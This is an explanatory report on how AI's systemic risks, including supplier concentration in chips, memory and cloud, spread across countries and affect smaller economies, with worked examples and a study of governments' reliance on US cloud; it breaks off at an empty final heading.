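# How the systemic risks of AI are distributed across countries, including smaller economies

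## What systemic risk means across borders

Systemic risk is the risk that one failure damages a whole system, either by spreading through connections or by striking many parts at once. Economists developed the idea for banks. Researchers and governments now also apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), because hospitals, banks and ministries in many countries rely on a small number of AI models and the data centres that run them. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts, listed a "global AI divide" and "single points of failure" among AI's systemic risks.

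Companies in the United States and China build most of the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. According to Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (2025), three US companies also hold roughly 70% of the world market for on-demand cloud computing, and three Chinese companies hold much of the rest. Most other countries are customers. When something goes wrong with AI, the harm might stay in the countries that build it. It might also reach the customers, and even countries that use hardly any AI, through trade, finance, migration, computer networks or war.

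### The term in finance and in complex systems

In *Systemic Risk*, a survey for the European Central Bank, De Bandt and Hartmann (2000) distinguish a narrow sense of the term from a broad one. In the narrow sense, bad news about one bank, or its collapse, damages other banks one after another. They call such an event strong if it brings down banks that were previously solvent. The broad sense also includes a severe shock, such as a recession, that hurts many banks at once without spreading from bank to bank. They add that the concept also applies outside finance, with epidemic disease as perhaps the most natural example.

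After the 2008 crisis, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published an official definition of systemic risk. Their *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines it as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning production and jobs outside finance. A fall in share prices that makes people poorer counts only if it also stops a financial service from working or makes that service much more expensive.

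This definition rests on what economists call a negative externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. A bank weighs its own risks and returns and has little reason to consider what its collapse would do to everyone else. The three bodies also give three criteria for judging how much an institution matters to the system: its size, how easily others could replace its services, and how closely it is connected to other institutions. A small firm that settles payments for everybody can matter more than a much larger one with many competitors. Small institutions can also matter as a group if they tend to get into trouble together.

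Researchers who study complex systems emphasize the links between parts when they explain systemic risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) draw on that work in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* to argue that when parts depend tightly on one another, a small disturbance can grow into a collapse that nobody could have foreseen by examining each part alone. The European Union's AI Act uses the term differently, to mean large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that this ties the risk to a property of individual models, whereas in finance the term refers to risk from interactions, so a smaller model built deep into critical infrastructure may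 escape notice.

### Where a failure starts, who bears the harm, who can prevent it

Discussions of AI risk often merge these three questions, though their answers can be three different countries. Suppose a company in country A trains a model and overlooks a fault in it. A cloud firm runs the model from data centres in country B, and hospitals in country C use it to schedule operations. If the fault makes the schedules unusable, a failure that started in country A affects patients in country C.

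It is harder to say who could have prevented the harm. The developer could have found the fault, and Country A's government could have required the tests that would have found it. Country B's regulators have authority over the data centres, but those were working properly. Country C could do nothing about the fault, but if its hospitals had kept a second scheduling system, the fault would have disrupted them for only an hour. So "who can prevent it" has to cover both stopping the failure and limiting the damage, and a country that can't stop a failure may still be able to do a good deal to limit the damage.

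### Two views of where the risk lies

On one view, the risk sits mainly in the countries that build and use the most AI. This view is based on direct exposure, meaning how much a country can be affected by AI that is used or fails within its borders. For example, an AI outage would not directly disrupt a hospital that had never adopted AI. Countries that use AI heavily have handed more work to automated systems, given those systems more access to company networks and invested more money in the industry, so they have more to lose on each count. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes a similar idea from the AI Act, that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach.

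An older argument in international relations could also support this view. Political scientists of the liberal school Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye held that dependence in global networks is mostly mutual and that lopsided networks even out over time. Nye later added that states whose economies and computer systems are entangled have less reason to attack one another, because the attacker would also be harmed. If they are right, the countries at the centre of AI supply have strong reasons of their own to keep it running, and their customers are safer than they appear.

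The opposing view starts from indirect exposure, which is how much a country can suffer from AI's effects on other countries it depends on. A country with almost no AI may still export to a country that uses it heavily, borrow from that country's banks, or rely partly on wages its citizens earn there. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues warn in *AI and systemic risk* that a small number of AI providers can become single points of failure for finance, and they call for international standards so that actions in one jurisdiction do not create fragilities in others. On this view, countries that depend on foreign AI providers are also less able to respond, because the engineers, spare computers and legal authority over the AI companies are mostly in other countries.

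Both views are plausible, and they conflict less than they seem to. Examining the two ways harm crosses a border helps show where they differ.

### Transmission

In transmission, damage in one country causes damage in another, which is systemic risk in De Bandt and Hartmann's narrow sense. In a hypothetical example, an AI failure sets off a slump in a large country, which then buys 20% less from a small one. If sales to the large country had equaled 10% of the small country's output, the small country loses 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2% of its output, although nothing failed there. This loss would occur even if the small country owned no AI systems.

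This calculation is only a first estimate because it assumes that the small country finds no other buyers and produces the full value of its exports itself. If imported parts make up half that value, the loss at home is closer to 1%. But people who lose their jobs also spend less in local shops, which increases the loss.

Now suppose that the large economy is fifty times the size of the small one and loses 1% of its own output. Its loss is 25 times the small country's in money, but half as large as a share of output. Most of the world's damage is therefore in the large country, while the small country's finance minister will conclude, also correctly, that the year's worst AI event happened abroad. A fair part of the disagreement between the two views comes from this choice of units. The rest depends on evidence about how strong the links are and how quickly a country can replace what it loses.

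### Shared dependency

Shared dependency means that many users or countries rely on one supplier, model or facility, so its failure affects all of them at once without spreading from one to another. In a second invented example, three countries each face a 1% chance per year that their AI supplier fails. If they use separate suppliers whose failures are independent, the chance that all three suppliers fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If they share one supplier, the chance that all three countries lose it in the same year is one in a hundred.

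| Chance in a given year | Three separate, independent suppliers | One common supplier |
|---|---|---|
| A particular country fails | 1% | 1% |
| At least one country fails | about 3% | 1% |
| All three fail together | 0.0001% (once in a million years) | 1% (once in a hundred years) |

Each country's own risk is the same in both columns. With a common supplier, there are fewer bad years, but each one hits all three countries. A country that fails alone can ask its neighbours for spare capacity and engineers, but when all three fail together, they look for the same replacement at the same time.

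No country acting alone has much reason to avoid sharing a supplier. Suppose the common supplier is twice as reliable as the others and fails once in 200 years. Each country then makes itself safer by signing up, but a joint failure is still 5,000 times as likely as it was with three separate suppliers. This is the same externality as in banking, with countries in place of banks.

Customers may also find it hard to buy AI systems that fail independently of each other. Hacker and colleagues describe "multi-model" failures, in which different models go wrong together because their makers trained them on similar data or built them in similar ways. Contracts with three companies may therefore give less protection than three independent systems would, and customers can rarely check how much less.

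Contagion and a common shock can operate in the same crisis, as Montagna, Torri and Covi argue for banks in *On the origin of systemic risk* (2020), and they are difficult to tell apart afterwards. De Bandt and Hartmann found that many tests for contagion between banks had not ruled out a common cause. They thought the distinction mattered for policy, because an emergency loan to one bank may halt contagion early, whereas a shock to the whole economy calls for broader measures. Countries also need different remedies for the two problems. A wider range of customers and some savings help protect a country against a crisis transmitted from abroad, but not against the failure of a supplier it shares with other countries. For that, it needs a second supplier that does not fail for the same reasons.

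### Weaponised interdependence

The failures so far have been accidents, but a government can also cause such a loss on purpose. *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), is the standard account of how this happens. The term refers to states using their control of a network's central points to watch others or cut them off.

Farrell and Newman begin with how networks grow. Newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, because a service is worth more when more people use it and because one central intermediary costs less than many separate arrangements. Over time, a few hubs carry most of the traffic. Businesses build these hubs for profit, without foreign policy in mind, and most of the hubs have ended up in rich industrial countries, above all the United States. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information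 that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a central observer can see everyone. The state can also deny others the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

To cut other countries out of a network, a state needs domestic laws and institutions that let it order this, as well as authority over the hub. Farrell and Newman show this by comparing two networks. In SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments, the United States and its allies could monitor and exclude others as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could monitor others without asking its allies, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering that other countries be cut out. American wealth and military strength were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference.

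The US sanctions on Iran show how one country's decision can impose costs on companies in others. When Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, many of the renewed penalties applied to foreign firms, including firms that might have no presence in America. European companies bore part of the cost, and their governments could do little except protest.

Farrell and Newman argue that hubs reinforce themselves over the short to medium term, contrary to the liberal expectation that such imbalances fade, though they allow that networks may change in the longer run. They exclude commodity markets with many sellers, where a buyer who loses one supplier goes to another. How far the theory fits AI therefore depends on whether users who lose access to a model can switch to another, as wheat buyers can, or rely on a hub, as banks rely on SWIFT. The rivalry between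 two powers may also matter. Lehdonvirta and colleagues studied where cloud companies put their data centres, and they argue that countries facing both American and Chinese hubs keep some freedom to choose between them.

### Smaller economies: size, income and openness

In this report, a smaller economy is a country too small to build frontier AI alone. The group ranges from city states to countries with tens of millions of people, and its members differ in wealth and in how much they trade. Singapore, for example, is rich, and its yearly trade is worth more than its yearly output, while Rwanda is poor and trades far less relative to its output.

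Size, income and openness affect a country's risk in different ways. Openness, meaning trade relative to output, drives transmission. The small country's 2% loss in the example above did not depend on its size, and a country of 200 million people with the same share of sales at stake would also lose 2%. Size matters more for what a country can do about a risk, such as whether it can pay for large data centres or get a foreign supplier to negotiate. Countries with higher income, meaning output per person, tend to use more AI, which raises their direct exposure, but they can also better afford savings and a backup supplier.

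If a study found that AI shocks hit small countries harder, any of the three could be the cause, and each has a different remedy. Buying jointly with other countries helps a country whose problem is its size, but does little for one whose problem is that half its exports go to one customer.

Farrell and Newman distinguish a country's place in a network from the size of its market and from its dependence on any single partner. Belgium, with about twelve million people, is home to SWIFT, and a few other smaller economies hold similar positions in chipmaking.

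## Trade in chips and other AI goods

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on silicon. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips. Every country that buys the chips depends on both companies, even if it has never traded with the Netherlands.

AI-enabling goods are the traded goods that companies use to build computing systems for AI, such as minerals, chemicals, lithography machines, chips and servers. A few smaller economies earn much of their export income from these goods, and almost every country imports them, either directly or inside other products.

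### From minerals to applications

China refined more than 91% of the world's rare earths in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures quoted in *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (Klimek, Baum and colleagues, 2025). China also dominates the production of gallium and germanium, two other metals that chipmakers need. Russia and South Africa together supply 80–90% of the world's palladium, which protects and connects chips, according to *Concentration risks in the global AI supply chain* (2026), a study by the trade credit insurer Atradius.

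The Netherlands exports more chipmaking machinery than any other country. Japan, Singapore and the United States are also large exporters, but none of them makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. In chip design, the American company Nvidia has over 80% of the market for data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors on which developers train most AI models.

After TSMC makes the processors, they must be joined to memory and other parts in a step called advanced packaging. In GTR's *Highly concentrated trade flows pose growing risks to AI supply chain*, the Atradius economist Theo Smid says that TSMC controls roughly 90% of the capacity for this step and calls it the tightest constraint at present. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI processor. More routine assembly and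 testing is spread across more countries, including Vietnam and Malaysia.

China is the largest exporter of finished equipment such as servers, network switches and laptops, with 27% of world exports. Mexico and Thailand also depend on this trade, which makes up 8% of Mexico's goods exports and 7% of Thailand's.

Cloud companies then install the servers and rent out computing power. The United States has 5,427 operational data centres, 45% of the world's total, according to Allianz Trade's *AI is rewiring global trade* (2026). Smaller economies are mostly customers at this stage, though some also host data centres for foreign companies.

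Customs data are little help in measuring trade in AI models and applications, because software crosses borders without going through customs. In *The geography of AI firms*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) counted companies instead. They started with a commercial database of firms, used a language model to separate AI producers from firms that only use AI, and checked the results by hand. They found 1,246 producers in 32 economies, with nearly 700 in the United States and around 250 in China. Israel has 42, Canada 22 and Taiwan 20.

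The AI firms in the database fall into five layers: computing hardware, cloud and related infrastructure, data tools, models, and applications. Most economies specialise. In Taiwan, South Korea and Switzerland, most of the value of AI firms is in hardware, while in Israel, Singapore and Sweden it is in applications. However, the database includes only firms worth more than $500 million, so a country with many small AI companies but no large one would appear to have none.

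A list of firms also leaves out who supplies whom. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract these links from over 13,000 public documents and map a network of about 9,700 organisations. Such a network can show, for example, that a hospital software company in Kenya that rents an American model also depends on the developer's cloud provider, the designer of that provider's chips and TSMC. Cen and colleagues started their search from 36 large model developers and could not include private deals, so their map is most detailed around the biggest firms and probably has little detail on companies in smaller economies.

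### How large the trade is

The World Trade Organization (WTO) lists about 100 customs codes for AI-enabling goods. Atradius used this list to calculate that world exports of these goods reached $3.1 trillion in 2024, three times as much as ten years earlier. Chips and other intermediate inputs made up $2.4 trillion, equipment $721 billion, and raw materials and chemicals $48 billion. In each category, the 15 largest exporters accounted for 85–90% of exports.

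That share is less alarming than it sounds, because fifteen countries can compete with one another, and a buyer who falls out with one may be able to turn to the others. Concentration is worst in particular products, such as EUV machines. The list is also broad, including $146 billion of portable computers, most of which people buy for reasons that have little to do with AI.

The countries that depend most on these exports are mainly small or medium-sized:

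| Economy | AI-enabling goods as a share of its goods exports, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | 65% |
| Hong Kong | 56% |
| Philippines | 45% |
| Singapore | 41% |
| Malaysia | 39% |
| China | 18% |
| United States | 13% |

China is the largest exporter in money, but a fall in demand would take a much bigger share of Taiwan's or Malaysia's exports.

Estimates of how much AI added to recent trade growth vary. Atradius attributes about one-third of world trade growth in 2025 to AI-enabling goods. The WTO's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) attributes almost half of that year's growth in goods trade to AI-related investment. An earlier WTO estimate for the first half of 2025 was 43%, according to PYMNTS's *WTO Says AI-Related Goods Drove 43% of Global Trade Growth*.

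The 43% share of trade growth attributed to AI-related goods is consistent with the other figures. Trade in these goods rose by nearly 20% to $1.92 trillion, an increase of about $0.32 trillion. They made up 15% of trade, so all other goods came to about $10.9 trillion. Trade in other goods grew by a little under 4%, or roughly $0.42 trillion. AI-related goods therefore accounted for 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.42), or 43%, of the total increase.

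A similar check is possible for all of 2025. Allianz Trade puts exports of AI-enabling goods that year at $3.8 trillion, which is $0.7 trillion more than Atradius's figure for 2024. World goods exports rose by about $1.7 trillion, according to the WTO, so AI-enabling goods would account for about 41% of the increase. This estimate is rough because it combines two companies' figures, but it is closer to the WTO's figure than to one-third. Atradius also states in its closing summary that AI-enabling goods make up a third of all world trade, which must be a mistake, since its own figure of $3.1 trillion was about 13% of world goods exports in 2024.

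AI investment strongly affects other countries because so much of it is spent on imports. The WTO cites estimates that imports make up 70–90% of spending on computer equipment and AI investment, compared with about 36% for investment in general and less than 2% for construction. An American company that spends an extra $1 billion on AI hardware may therefore buy $700–900 million of it abroad. Exporters such as Taiwan and Malaysia gain while the AI investment boom lasts and stand to lose when it ends.

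### Ownership and location

Export figures record where goods are shipped from, which may not be where they were made or where the owner is. Hong Kong manufactures very few processors but is among the main exporters because goods pass through it on their way elsewhere. Figures for services have the same problem. Ireland exported $173 billion of information and communication services in 2024, more than the United States, largely because American multinationals bill their foreign customers from there, as Allianz Trade explains.

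*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) presents a map, made at the University of Cambridge, that divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data centre capacity. A country can hold a position in an element because a company headquartered there supplies it or because the work takes place there, and the report treats these separately.

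Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of the 137 activities takes place in Switzerland. By contrast, Vietnam hosts four of the activities, including contract assembly and testing of chips, but Vietnamese companies hold only one position.

Switzerland is more involved in AI supply than Vietnam when measured by its companies, but less involved when measured by what is produced on its territory. If a flood closes a foreign-owned chip assembly plant in Vietnam, Vietnamese workers lose wages and the country loses exports, while the foreign owner loses profits and decides whether to rebuild there or move. If a flood closes a Swiss company's plant abroad, Swiss shareholders lose money but few people in Switzerland lose their jobs.

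The power to prevent harm is also divided between governments. Vietnam's government can set rules for flood defences and power supply at the plant. The owner's home government may be able to ban the company from selling to certain customers, and Vietnam's government would find that ban hard to overrule. However, Liu and Turobov warn that hosting a headquarters or a factory does not by itself give a government control.

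Chip supply can be disrupted when a chipmaker's owner and its operations are in different countries. In late 2025, a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, stopped its chip exports from China. According to Smid, European carmakers came within weeks of halting production. Their factories were undamaged and the chips were fairly simple, but carmakers keep only small stocks.

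Governments may also overlook positions they already hold. Liu and Turobov cite a review of 117 policy documents in which a third of the 137 elements never appeared. Four elements, including public subsidies and standards bodies, accounted for about a third of all references. Their map is limited because it counts positions without weighing them, so ASML's monopoly can count the same as a modest share of a crowded market.

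### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure dependence on suppliers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Suppose a country buys 70% of its servers from one country, 20% from a second and 10% from a third. Its index is

0.70² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54.

A country with a single supplier scores 1, and one with three equal suppliers scores about 0.33. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score. Here 1 ÷ 0.54 is about 1.9, so the country's imports are slightly more concentrated than if they came equally from two suppliers.

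Rishabh and Shreeti adapt the same calculation so that a higher score means a more even spread. They square each layer's share of a country's AI-firm value, add the five squares and subtract the total from 1. A country with all its value in one layer scores 0, and one with equal value in all five scores 0.8.

The index can understate a country's dependence on a single producer. If all three server suppliers use TSMC's chips, the country still depends on one manufacturer. Researchers have to trace the trade back beyond the last seller to find such dependencies.

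### Dependencies behind direct imports

Klimek and colleagues did this for rare earths, using trade records from 2007 to 2023. They built a network of 168 products that runs from rare-earth compounds through ceramics and magnets to electronics and machinery. They identified which products are inputs to others by combining a language model's descriptions of production with a statistical test of whether countries that import more of one product also export more of another. A product's tier is the number of steps between it and the raw material.

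For each product, they then calculated "systemic trade risk", which covers a country's suppliers, the suppliers' own suppliers, and so on. They first give every trading link a weight:

weight of a link = seller's share of the buyer's imports × seller's political instability

Instability runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a World Bank score. The weights along a chain of links are multiplied together, and the results for all chains are added up. Mathematically, if V is the table of all the weights, this is the series V + V² + V³ and so on, where V covers direct suppliers, V² the suppliers' suppliers, and each further power one more step. (Their formula also adds a constant 1 for the country itself.)

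In an invented example, Country C buys half its magnets from Country A and half from Country B, each with an instability of 0.2. The direct risk is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. But A and B buy all their magnets from Country D, whose instability is 0.5. The chain from D through A adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the chain through B adds the same. Country C's total risk is therefore 0.3, which is 50% higher than the risk from its direct imports, even though D does not appear in its import statistics.

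Klimek and colleagues found that direct measures of dependence stayed roughly flat over the period, while systemic trade risk rose in all five of their country groups. A government that tracked only its direct import shares would have missed this increase. They attribute it to growing reliance on a few processing hubs. Political stability also declined worldwide, but too little to explain the increase.

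China was in the group with the lowest dependence and the most influence over other countries' risk. Small, poor economies such as Gambia, Djibouti and Laos were in the most dependent group and had almost no influence. The European Union, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan were less dependent than most, but much more dependent than China. Countries whose inputs carried high systemic risk also tended to make less progress later in exporting rare-earth products, though this correlation does not show that the risk was the cause.

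The method is limited by coarse customs codes, and the language model may have linked some products wrongly. The study also gives no score for AI chips. But the chip trade has the same layered structure, so there is little reason to expect direct imports to be a better guide for chips.

### How quickly buyers can replace a supplier

Export values are a poor measure of the harm from losing a supplier. Raw materials and chemicals make up only about 1.5% of exports of AI-enabling goods by value, yet Atradius warns that losing supplies of germanium or high-purity silicon could quickly affect chip production, because there are very few alternative sources. Laptop exports are worth far more, but a buyer who can't get one brand can usually get another.

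Whether a factory can keep running through a shortage depends on whether its stocks last until it can replace the missing parts. A factory with four weeks of parts can keep running if finding a new supplier takes three weeks, but if it takes a year, the factory faces about eleven months without parts, even if it used to spend little on them. Smid expects a shortage of simple chips to hit carmakers quickly. He expects a disruption in advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory to take longer to show but to be more severe, with the lost supply harder to replace.

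Replacing a supplier can be slow, as the case of rare earths shows. In 2010 China cut its export quota by 40% and briefly halted exports to Japan during a territorial dispute, an early sign of the bargaining power that a chokepoint can give. The Mountain Pass mine in California resumed operations in 2017, and by 2020, ten years after the cut, it supplied about 15% of the world's rare-earth oxide. Klimek and colleagues note that most of its output still went to China for processing, so the United States remained dependent at that step.

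### Memory chips and the price of a phone

So far the buyers at risk have mostly been factories and data centres, but AI's demand for memory chips has also affected ordinary shoppers, including people in countries that use little AI. This effect is the same kind of externality as in a systemic banking crisis, but it isn't a systemic crisis in that sense because nothing failed.

Phones and AI data centres compete for the same memory-making capacity. The market research firm IDC estimates that multi-year supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available capacity, according to *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported in October that memory costs had risen about 350% since the previous year.

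A 350% rise in memory prices affects cheap phones most. If the memory in a $120 phone used to cost $10, the rise adds $35, or 29% of the phone's price. A $1,000 phone with $30 of memory costs $105 more to make, or about 11% of its price. Makers of cheap phones have thin margins, and many are dropping their cheapest models instead of selling them at a loss.

IDC published new forecasts on December 2, 2026. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) and 凤凰网 give the main figures, and readers can calculate the 2025 average price and total shipments from them.

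| | 2025 | 2027 forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped worldwide | about 1,267 million | 953 million | −25% |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | about 180 million | −66% |
| Average price | about $455 | $682 | +50% |

*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that makers are likely to raise prices by 10–30%. The average price rises by more, 50%, because cheap phones will also make up a smaller share of sales. If phones under $200 cost $130 on average in 2025, all other phones must have averaged about $690. If both averages stayed the same and only the mix of phones shifted to IDC's 2027 forecast, the overall average would rise to about $585. On this assumption, the change in mix explains more than half of the increase. Some of that change is due to higher prices, since a phone that goes from $190 to $220 leaves the under-$200 group.

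For someone with $150 to spend on a phone, the average price matters less than whether any phone is still sold for $150. Such buyers are more common in poorer countries, and the regional forecasts fit that pattern. IDC expects smartphone shipments in 2027 to fall by 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa, 16.2% in China and only 4.5% in Western Europe. An earlier forecast, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026), noted that interest-free payment plans reduce the impact on buyers in countries such as the United States and Britain.

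Apart from China's, these figures cover whole regions, whose countries can differ widely. The Middle East and Africa region, for example, includes both Qatar and Malawi, and the fall may well be steeper in Malawi. A fall in shipments also does not mean that as many people go without a phone, because many buyers are keeping their old ones longer. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects world shipments to fall by 6% in 2027, about half of IDC's 12.6%, though both expect shipments of cheap phones to fall most.

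The memory chip shortage began with orders from AI companies, most of them American, and phone buyers in Africa and Asia bear part of the cost. South Korea, the largest exporter of memory chips, gains from the higher prices. Memory makers could relieve the shortage by expanding production, but IDC expects no improvement in supply before the second half of 2028. Until then, Malawi's government can cut any taxes it has on phones, but it can do little about the price of memory.

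## Government reliance on US cloud in 158 countries

Customs records cover servers and memory chips, but not the computing power that governments rent from foreign companies. A tax authority that runs its online filing service on Amazon's cloud imports no hardware, yet its citizens can't file online if Amazon's service stops. *Technology dependence from scale economies*, a November 2026 working paper by Lehdonvirta, Kilpi and Kässi of Aalto University in Finland, is the first worldwide comparison of how far governments rely on American cloud companies. It estimates who runs the computers that deliver 23,876 public-sector digital services in 158 countries, or about 150 per country.

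| Country | Estimated share of public-sector digital services on US cloud |
|---|---|
| Bahrain | 81% |
| Singapore | 76% |
| United Kingdom | 51% |
| Japan | 49% |
| Italy | 26% |
| Argentina | 3% |
| South Korea | 1% |
| China and many lower-income countries | none |

The shares depend on which company hosts a service, regardless of where the data centre is, so some of Singapore's 76% may well run on computers in Singapore. Even then, Lehdonvirta and colleagues noted in their 2025 study of data centres that the US Cloud Act of 2018 can give American authorities access to data held by US companies anywhere in the world. The US government could also make these companies stop serving a sanctioned customer.

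### Inferring the host from public records

No internet standard requires websites to state who hosts them, and procurement records are often incomplete or out of date. In *Detecting digital dependence*, a master's thesis that Lehdonvirta supervised, Kilpi (2025) tested another way to identify hosts. A statistical model learns the externally visible features of each kind of host from websites whose hosts have been confirmed, and can then classify other websites.

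To confirm who hosted government websites, Kilpi sent freedom-of-information requests to central government bodies in the United Kingdom and Finland between May and August 2025. A collaborator sent similar requests in the Philippines, where only citizens may file them. Officials gave complete answers for 61 of 108 British websites and 139 of 171 Finnish ones. After removing ambiguous answers, Kilpi had 250 websites with a known host. None of them used a Chinese cloud, so Kilpi added 19 that did, identified mostly through contracts, award notices and press releases, for a total of 269.

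Kilpi then collected four kinds of public record for each website:

| Record | What it shows | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Name server | Who runs the directory that turns the site's name into a numerical address | An agency can buy this service from a company that does not host the site |
| Network | Who operates the block of addresses from which the site answers | A delivery network in front of the site can hide the real host |
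| Mail server | Who handles the organisation's email | A ministry can use Microsoft for email and host its website elsewhere |
| Security certificate | Who vouches for the site's encrypted connection | Websites with very different hosts use the same free issuer |

The model combines these records because any one of them can be wrong. If a health agency's website is served from Amazon's network, Amazon is probably the host. But if the site is served from a content delivery network, which keeps copies of web pages close to readers, the network record reveals little about the host. In that case, if the agency's name and mail servers both belong to Microsoft, Microsoft's cloud is a reasonable guess.

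Kilpi tried several kinds of model. One of the simplest, logistic regression, gives each record a weight for or against each type of host and turns the total into a probability. In this model, email handled by Google was, surprisingly, a strong sign that a website was not on one of the big American clouds. Kilpi tested each kind of model by dividing the 269 websites into five groups and predicting each group after training on the other four.

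The models were right 80–84% of the time when they only separated the three big US clouds (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) from everything else. Always guessing "US cloud" would have been right 56.5% of the time. The models did worse at naming individual companies. Most failed to identify a single website hosted by Google or by any particular Chinese provider, because they had few examples to learn from.

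### How errors affect a country's figure

An error rate of almost one in five sounds too high for comparing countries, but errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. One of Kilpi's models sorted websites into US cloud, Chinese cloud and other. Its reported scores imply that it recognised 123 of the 152 websites on US cloud, or 81%, and wrongly added 16 of the 117 others, or 14%. If half of a country's services were on US cloud, this model would report

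0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.475,

or about 48%, which is close to the truth even though many of the individual labels are wrong.

Under the same model, the measured share would be 14% for a country that used no US cloud and 81% for one that used only US cloud. Errors like these make countries look more alike than they are, so they would not create a large gap between two similar countries. The published figures range from zero to 81%, which is wider than this model would normally produce, so the 158-country study must have a lower error rate in at least some countries. That is plausible for China, where a website with Chinese name servers, mail and network looks nothing like one on Amazon's cloud.

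A greater concern is that nearly all of Kilpi's confirmed websites come from Britain, Finland and the Philippines. In Argentina, some websites would use local hosting companies that are missing from this training data, and Kilpi's models ignore any unfamiliar record. Their accuracy in the three countries is therefore a poor guide to how often they would be wrong in Argentina.

The UK figures also depend on which services researchers count. In the freedom-of-information answers, 47 of 61 British services, or 77%, were on one of the big US clouds, compared with 51% in the later study. The error rates above would turn a true 77% into a reported 66%, which explains less than half of the difference. The rest probably comes from the choice of services. Kilpi's thesis covered only central government, not local councils or state-owned companies.

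### Why a theory of networks does not fit

In the theory of weaponised interdependence, hubs grow because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections. Lehdonvirta, Kilpi and Kässi find that this does not explain why some governments rely on US cloud much more than others.

Cloud hosting differs from the networks for which Farrell and Newman developed the theory. Banks join SWIFT because other banks use it, but a ministry gains very little when a ministry abroad uses the same cloud. Large cloud companies benefit instead from economies of scale, because they can spread the cost of research and software over many customers. Whether a country can match this advantage depends largely on the size of its own market, which a map of network connections does not show.

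Political alignment does not explain the figures well either. Japan and South Korea are both rich allies of the United States, but Japan's share is 49% and South Korea's is 1%. The United Kingdom relies on US cloud about twice as much as Italy, another ally. In their earlier study, however, Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that countries with a history of conflict with the United States were much less likely to host American companies' data centres, which may help explain why China's share is zero.

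The finding concerns only how governments came to depend on US cloud, so the other half of the theory, about what a state can do with a hub, still applies. If the US government ordered American companies to stop serving Singapore, the effect would be the same whether Singapore had chosen them for their connections or their low costs.

### The scale-or-labour model

Lehdonvirta, Kilpi and Kässi propose a different explanation, the "scale-or-labour" model. A government can avoid foreign cloud in two ways. It can use a domestic cloud, but the research and development behind one costs much the same however many people it serves, so a small country pays far more per person. Or it can use simpler technology and more staff, which is expensive where wages are high. Large countries can afford a domestic cloud and poor countries can afford the extra staff, but small rich countries can't afford either.

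Suppose foreign cloud costs a government $50 per person per year, a domestic cloud has a fixed cost of $1 billion a year, and doing the same work by hand takes four hours per person per year. The domestic cloud would cost $200 per person in a country of 5 million people and $20 in a country of 50 million. Doing the work by hand would cost $160 per person at a wage of $40 an hour and $20 at a wage of $5.

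| Country | Foreign cloud | Domestic cloud | Manual work | Cheaper than foreign cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and rich | $50 | $200 | $160 | Nothing |
| Large and rich | $50 | $20 | $160 | Domestic cloud |
| Small and poor | $50 | $200 | $20 | Manual work |
| Large and poor | $50 | $20 | $20 | Both |

With these numbers, a domestic cloud is cheaper than foreign cloud in any country with more than 20 million people ($1 billion ÷ $50), and manual work is cheaper than foreign cloud wherever the wage is below $12.50 an hour ($50 ÷ 4). Foreign cloud is therefore the cheapest choice only for a small, rich country, one with fewer than 20 million people and wages above $12.50 an hour.

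The table also shows how much bargaining power each country has. The foreign company could raise its price from $50 to almost $160 before the small rich country had a cheaper alternative. If the company withdrew, manual work would cost that country an extra $110 per person, or $550 million a year. The country would also need about 11,000 full-time employees to do the 20 million hours of work, and no government can hire and train that many people in a week.

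The example leaves out the running costs of a domestic cloud and any differences in quality between the three options. It also leaves out the cost of switching, which a government that already uses a cloud would have to pay. Britain's competition authority found that barriers to entry and lock-in protect Amazon and Microsoft and make switching rare, according to The Next Web (2026).

### How well the model fits

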